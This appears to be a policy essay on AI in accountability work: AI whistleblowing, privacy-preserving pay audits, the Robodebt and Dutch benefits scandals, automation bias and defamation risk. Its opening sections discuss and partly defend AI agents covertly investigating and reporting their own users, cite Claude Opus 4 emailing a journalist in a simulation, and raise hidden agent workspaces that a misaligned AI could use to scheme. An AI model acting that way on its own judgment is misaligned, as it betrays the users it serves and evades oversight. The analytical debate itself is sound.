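Supporters of AI reporting point out that people who report wrongdoing often suffer for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed careers in 43% to 57% of cases, and that only 13% of the whistleblowers had reported anonymously. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which probably leave out many who stayed anonymous and perhaps kept their jobs. Still, an AI agent has no career to lose, and as AI does more of the work inside companies, it may also be the only one to have read the relevant files.

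*AIs as Whistleblowers* applies this argument to AI companies. In its hypothetical example, an agent tuning a training system discovers that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the alerts. Telling the user would warn the suspect, so the agent reports to an internal channel instead.

The main objection is that an agent often lacks context. In another of the essay's examples, an engineer removes three safety tests with the note "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage, but two senior engineers had approved the change and better tests had replaced the old ones. An agent that checked those records would file no report, but one that emailed a regulator before checking would accuse an innocent person, and a later correction might not repair the damage. Someone could also plant false evidence to get a colleague investigated.

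People might also stop asking AI for advice if they think it could report what they tell it. A payroll manager who finds that her company has underpaid its cleaners may want to ask an assistant how to calculate what it owes them. If she thinks the assistant might report the company, she may ask nobody, and the cleaners may wait longer for their money. Lawyers keep most of what clients tell them confidential partly so that people will ask for advice freely. But even doctors and lawyers can break confidentiality in some cases, so this argument supports a high threshold for reporting more than it supports a complete ban.

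The essay argues that there would be little further loss of privacy, because agents would use only the access they already have and AI companies plan far more extensive monitoring anyway. This seems to overlook the purpose for which access was given. An employee who lets an agent sort her inbox has agreed only to that, and may reasonably object if the agent uses the same access to investigate her. The essay also suggests that agents may need workspaces and reasoning that a suspect can't see, so that the suspect doesn't notice the investigation. It concedes that a misaligned AI could also use these to scheme, so monitors would still need access to them.

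Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose rules instead of leaving the decision to the agent's conscience. Their scheme covers reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It would break a duty of secrecy and goes through an authorised channel.
- The agent had privileged access to the information.
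- It makes a serious allegation that fits the reliable evidence.
- It starts with internal compliance staff, unless the matter is urgent enough to go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator.

The institution that receives the report replaces the reporter's identity with a pseudonym, restricts access to the evidence and opens an investigation. If the internal channel fails, the report can move up to the auditor or regulator. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about an individual user separately, as exceptions to confidentiality, and favour very strong protection for people at home. They note that the law has not settled who is liable for a wrongful report, or whether EU whistleblower protections cover someone who sets up a machine to report.

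These rules would have stopped Claude Opus 4 from emailing a journalist, but an agent still can't easily tell whether an internal channel has failed. In the simulation with Amodei, the chief executive reviewed the evidence and disagreed, as either an honest or a dishonest manager might. It would be safer for the agent to send its concern to someone outside the management chain, such as an independent board member, and let that person decide whether to report it outside the institution. This would miss some wrongdoing when the whole board is complicit, but today's agents are not reliable enough to make that decision alone.

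### Answering one question without opening the files

An auditor can sometimes avoid reading any personal records. *Structured transparency* means using technical tools to control who receives what information, so that an auditor can learn the answer to an agreed question without seeing the underlying data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) presents it as a way to get more use out of sensitive information for a given loss of privacy.

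Suppose three supermarket chains promise that among night supervisors, women's average pay will be no more than 5% below men's. They don't want to show one another their payrolls, so each chain splits its total pay for these women into three random-looking numbers that add up to the real total. It sends one number to each of three computers run by separate organisations. The figures below are in thousands of pounds.

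| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Real total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain A | 700 | 900 | −400 | 1,200 |
| Chain B | −250 | 610 | 510 | 870 |
| Chain C | 1,100 | −300 | 630 | 1,430 |
| Sum | 1,550 | 1,210 | 740 | 3,500 |

Each computer receives only its own column and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to £3.5 million, the chains' combined pay for women, but no computer has enough information to work out what any one chain pays. The chains do the same for men's pay and for the number of men and women. If there are 120 women and 120 men, and the men earn £3.68 million in total, women earn £29,167 on average and men £30,667. The gap is 4.9%, so the group as a whole has met the target.

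Employers in Boston have used this technique, called *secure multi-party computation*, since 2015. They signed a pledge created after the mayor promised in 2013 to make the city the best in the country for working women. One round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the area's workforce, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. In the early payroll data, women earned 30 cents less for every dollar men earned, compared with 22 cents less in official figures, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report*. The signers aren't a random sample of employers, but they supplied figures that made them look worse than the official average, which they might not have done under their own names.

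By 2023 the measured gap had fallen by 30%, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). Part of any such fall could come from a change in which employers took part. A pooled result also can't show who kept the pledge. In the invented example, the gap might be 3.2% at Chain A, 3.3% at Chain B and 7.7% at Chain C. The group would pass even though Chain C had broken its promise. The chains could instead agree to a calculation that gives a separate "yes" or "no" for each of them, still without releasing any salaries.

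Published results can also reveal information about individuals. If a chain has only one female night supervisor, the average salary for women in that role is her salary. If the chain publishes a pay total of £1.2 million for 40 women, then £1.168 million for the remaining 39 after one leaves, anyone can work out that she earned £32,000, provided that nobody else's pay changed. Auditors therefore need to set a minimum group size and limit repeated questions, or add small random errors to the results.

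None of this stops a chain from entering false figures. An auditor could reduce that risk by comparing the inputs with payroll tax records, but someone would need access to those records. A chain could also remove its men from the comparison by giving them the title "senior supervisor". Even accurate figures for night supervisors would not show whether women have a fair chance of promotion to better-paid jobs.

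The method reveals only the answer to the question that the parties agreed to ask. This is its strength, but it also limits what an audit can discover. If managers at Chain C had decided by email to keep women off the better-paid shifts, the calculation might show a gap, but it would not reveal the email. An investigator would need a separate reason and separate permission to look for it.

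## How should an AI flag be checked before anyone acts on it?

Before anyone treats a flag as a finding, a person should compare it with the original documents and the institution should have a chance to reply. The amount of proof needed depends on the consequences. A journalist can follow up a weak flag, but a government needs far stronger evidence before it cuts off someone's money. Australia and the Netherlands severely harmed benefit claimants by acting on automated suspicions without adequate checks.

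### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a system known as Robodebt to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while claiming benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

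Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The software would infer that she had hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported no earnings. Her annual income record and her fortnightly reports are both correct, but they cover different periods.

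The government invited people to disprove the inference and demanded repayment from those who didn't. Joel Townsend, a law clinic director, says in the Australian legal magazine LSJ that this effectively moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipients. The demands covered periods as far back as 2010–11, so some people would have needed payslips several years old.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). One mother told the court that her son killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt she says he didn't owe. The government agreed to refund the money, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more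 than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it recovered.

An outside investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 failed to stop the scheme and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. A reviewer who sees only what the system's operator chooses to provide may therefore approve a system that doesn't work.

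### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a model that scored childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. The authority suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and asked them for more evidence, but refused to explain what was wrong or missing. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that civil servants had to review the flagged cases by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high. They therefore couldn't check whether the reasons for the score were sound.

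The software was only part of the problem. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020) blames rigid laws, officials and the courts for treating parents' small mistakes as fraud, and concludes that for years "parents never had a chance". The inquiry did not examine the risk profiles. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Identifying the victims has taken much longer than accusing them did. By January 2024, 68,376 people had applied for compensation and 33,335 had passed a first check that entitled them to €30,000, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). That check seems to have accepted many people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 such recipients. In September 2026, a foundation handling claims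 for additional compensation was processing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

Both scandals concerned individuals, whereas a large company has lawyers and records it can use to answer a flag. The systems were also much simpler than a language model. But a language model can still mistakenly compare two figures that cover different periods, and a small charity that depends on one grant may be almost as vulnerable as the Dutch parents were.

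### From flag to finding

An auditor can reduce these risks by following six steps:

1. Show the exact commitment and the evidence, with dates and links to the sources.
2. State how the auditor has interpreted the commitment.
3. Have a person check the sources.
4. Send the institution the evidence and invite a reply by a fixed date.
5. Publish the finding with the reply and the auditor's degree of confidence.
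6. Correct errors prominently, and have someone new decide any appeal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar safeguards for automated government decisions, including a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation and access to the algorithms for independent experts.

Suppose an auditor applies these steps to the promise in the supermarket chain's 2021 report to cut emissions from its delivery vans by 30% by 2025. An AI system finds that the vans emitted 50,000 tonnes in 2021 and 45,000 in 2025, a cut of only 10%, and flags the promise as broken. The flag shows the promise, both figures, and the interpretation used, which compares total emissions in 2025 with those in 2021.

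A reviewer opens the 2025 report and finds a footnote the system missed. Of the 45,000 tonnes, 7,000 came from a delivery firm the chain bought in 2023, whose vans were not in the 2021 figure. The cut for the original fleet is 24%.

The auditor sends this to the company and allows three weeks for a reply. The company shows that one depot counted 1,000 tonnes twice, which brings the cut to 26%. It also says it meant emissions per delivery, which fell by 33% because the vans made more deliveries. The auditor finds no mention of that measure before 2024 and keeps the ordinary reading, much as Full Fact's staff do when ministers reinterpret a pledge. The auditor publishes the verdict "not kept" with the per-delivery figure and the company's reply. It rates its confidence as moderate because nobody outside the company has checked the 2021 figure.

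Six months later, the company appeals. It has found fuel records that were missing from its 2021 total, which should have been 53,000 tonnes. A higher starting figure makes the target easier to meet, so a reviewer who didn't work on the original verdict asks for the fuel invoices. The invoices support the new total. The auditor changes the verdict to "kept", dates the correction and tells the newspapers that reported the original verdict.

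| Stage | 2021 (tonnes) | 2025 (tonnes) | Cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI flag | 50,000 | 45,000 | 10% |
| Reviewer reads the footnote | 50,000 | 38,000 | 24% |
| Company replies | 50,000 | 37,000 | 26% |
| Company appeals | 53,000 | 37,000 | 30% |

An institution's reply is useful only if the auditor is willing to change the result. Before publishing *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International sent its findings to the Dutch prime minister, revised some conclusions after the government answered, and sent the revisions back for another response. If an institution doesn't reply, the auditor should judge the evidence already collected instead of treating silence as an admission, as Robodebt did.

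The AI auditor's confidence ratings also need testing. If the auditor assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 findings and later has to reverse 30 of them, it should assign much lower confidence to similar findings in the future.

### Does human review work?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how it can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an audit, a reviewer could approve a false flag or overlook a broken promise that the software missed.

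The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did labelling tasks with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

But people can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Reviewers like these would reject many correct flags. The experiment didn't test whether people missed problems that the AI hadn't flagged.

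Experts seem less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, when they do familiar work. Of the studies covered by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four didn't. Most of the nine used either online workers with no stake in the task or experts doing unfamiliar work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their real jobs. Even so, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

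Estimates of automation bias also depend on how researchers measure it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often people agreed with the AI, which includes agreement with good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts cases in which a person was right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer.

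An auditor can use the stricter measure by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the system's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first also reduces over-reliance. The AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the report at the relevant footnote may therefore reduce over-reliance more than a fluent paragraph of reasoning.

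None of this helps much if the reviewer has too little time. Suppose one person has 75 hours, about two working weeks, to review the 1,350 flags in the earlier example. That leaves three minutes and 20 seconds per flag. Approving a flag takes one click, while rejecting it requires finding and explaining the error, so a hurried reviewer has a strong reason to approve. If the reviewer approves them all, the auditor will publish 950 false accusations labeled as checked by a person.

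The same reviewer could properly check 225 flags at 20 minutes each. The auditor should publish only those results until someone has time to check the rest. It could also plant some flags that it knows are wrong. If the reviewer approves 30 of 50 planted flags, about 570 of the 950 real errors would probably get through too. To find what the system missed, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the commitments it didn't flag.

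### Who is liable for a false accusation?

An auditor that publishes a false flag may face a defamation suit. In March 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. One summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An AI auditor could easily make the same kind of error, such as by confusing two companies in a list of lawsuits.

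The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports at least six defamation cases over AI output filed in American courts by November 2025. Some have since moved forward. In July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

A warning that AI makes mistakes may not protect whoever publishes its output. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a ruling against Google over AI summaries that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and found a disclaimer insufficient, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. Google said it would appeal. The decision resembles the American ruling that ChatGPT was the government's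 chosen instrument when officials used it to cancel humanities grants.

OpenAI won a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because the journalist who received a false answer about him had recognised it as a hallucination, according to The Daily Upside. An auditor could rarely use that defence, because it publishes its findings expecting people to believe them.

Ignoring complaints adds to the legal risk. James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's summaries still contained false claims about him long after he reported them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He has not yet proved this. In the United States, public figures suing for defamation generally have to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An auditor that knows 70% of its flags are wrong and publishes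 them all unchecked would struggle to deny that it was reckless.

### Legal threats against accurate auditors

A lawsuit can also silence an auditor whose findings are correct. In the 1990s, McDonald's sued two London campaigners over a leaflet about its conduct. After one of the longest trials in English history, the judge found some of the leaflet's claims false but others true, including that the company's advertising exploited children. The campaigners had little money and no legal aid, and in 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that their trial had been unfair.

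Few auditors would defend themselves for that long. A charity with an annual budget of £150,000 may withdraw an accurate finding if defending it in court would cost £200,000, even if its lawyers give it a 95% chance of winning. Lawsuits meant to silence critics are known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). A 2024 EU directive lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded cases early and make the claimant pay the costs, but it covers only disputes with a cross-border element. Many US states have their own anti-SLAPP laws.

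These laws do little about a threatening letter that never leads to a lawsuit. A file showing the sources, the reviewer's checks and the institution's reply would help an auditor resist such a threat, and might persuade an insurer or a larger news organisation to support the auditor. The auditor should also set a deadline for replies, so that an institution can't postpone publication indefinitely by promising more documents.

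### How much proof each consequence needs

Let *p* be the probability that an institution broke its commitment, *F* the harm of acting on a false flag and *M* the harm of ignoring a true one. Acting causes less expected harm than doing nothing when (1 − *p*)*F* is smaller than *pM*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If acting on a false flag does three times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the auditor needs to be more than 75% sure of the breach before acting.

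The table applies this formula with invented ratios.

| Consequence | *F* : *M* | Probability needed | Checks needed first |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A journalist follows a lead | 1 : 9 | 10% | None beyond reading the flag |
| An auditor lowers a public score | 3 : 1 | 75% | A person checks the sources and the institution can reply |
| A regulator imposes a fine | 9 : 1 | 90% | The institution can contest the evidence before an independent decision-maker |
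| A funder ends a grant | 19 : 1 | 95% | As for a fine, with payments continuing during an appeal |

These are not legal thresholds, and many civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than false. The order can also change, because a small fine may hurt a large company less than a bad public score would hurt a new one.

In the earlier example, 30% of the flags were right, which is enough for a journalist's lead but far too low for a public score. A Danish model that looked for benefit claimants who had secretly moved abroad did worse. Amnesty International found that 90% of the cases opened because of it were not fraud, according to Fortune (2024). A one-in-ten chance might justify a polite letter asking where someone lives. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, suspended parents' benefits before anyone had established that they had done anything wrong.

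Evidence can also be strong enough to justify one consequence but not another. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people over Robodebt and found, on the balance of probabilities, that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It published those findings but did not refer either person to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

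The Royal Commission recommended that officials generally not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, but a funder that sees signs of theft can't reasonably keep paying for a year while it waits for an appeal. The funder could hold back the next payment for a short fixed period, tell the grantee exactly why, and release the money automatically if nobody has confirmed the flag by the deadline.
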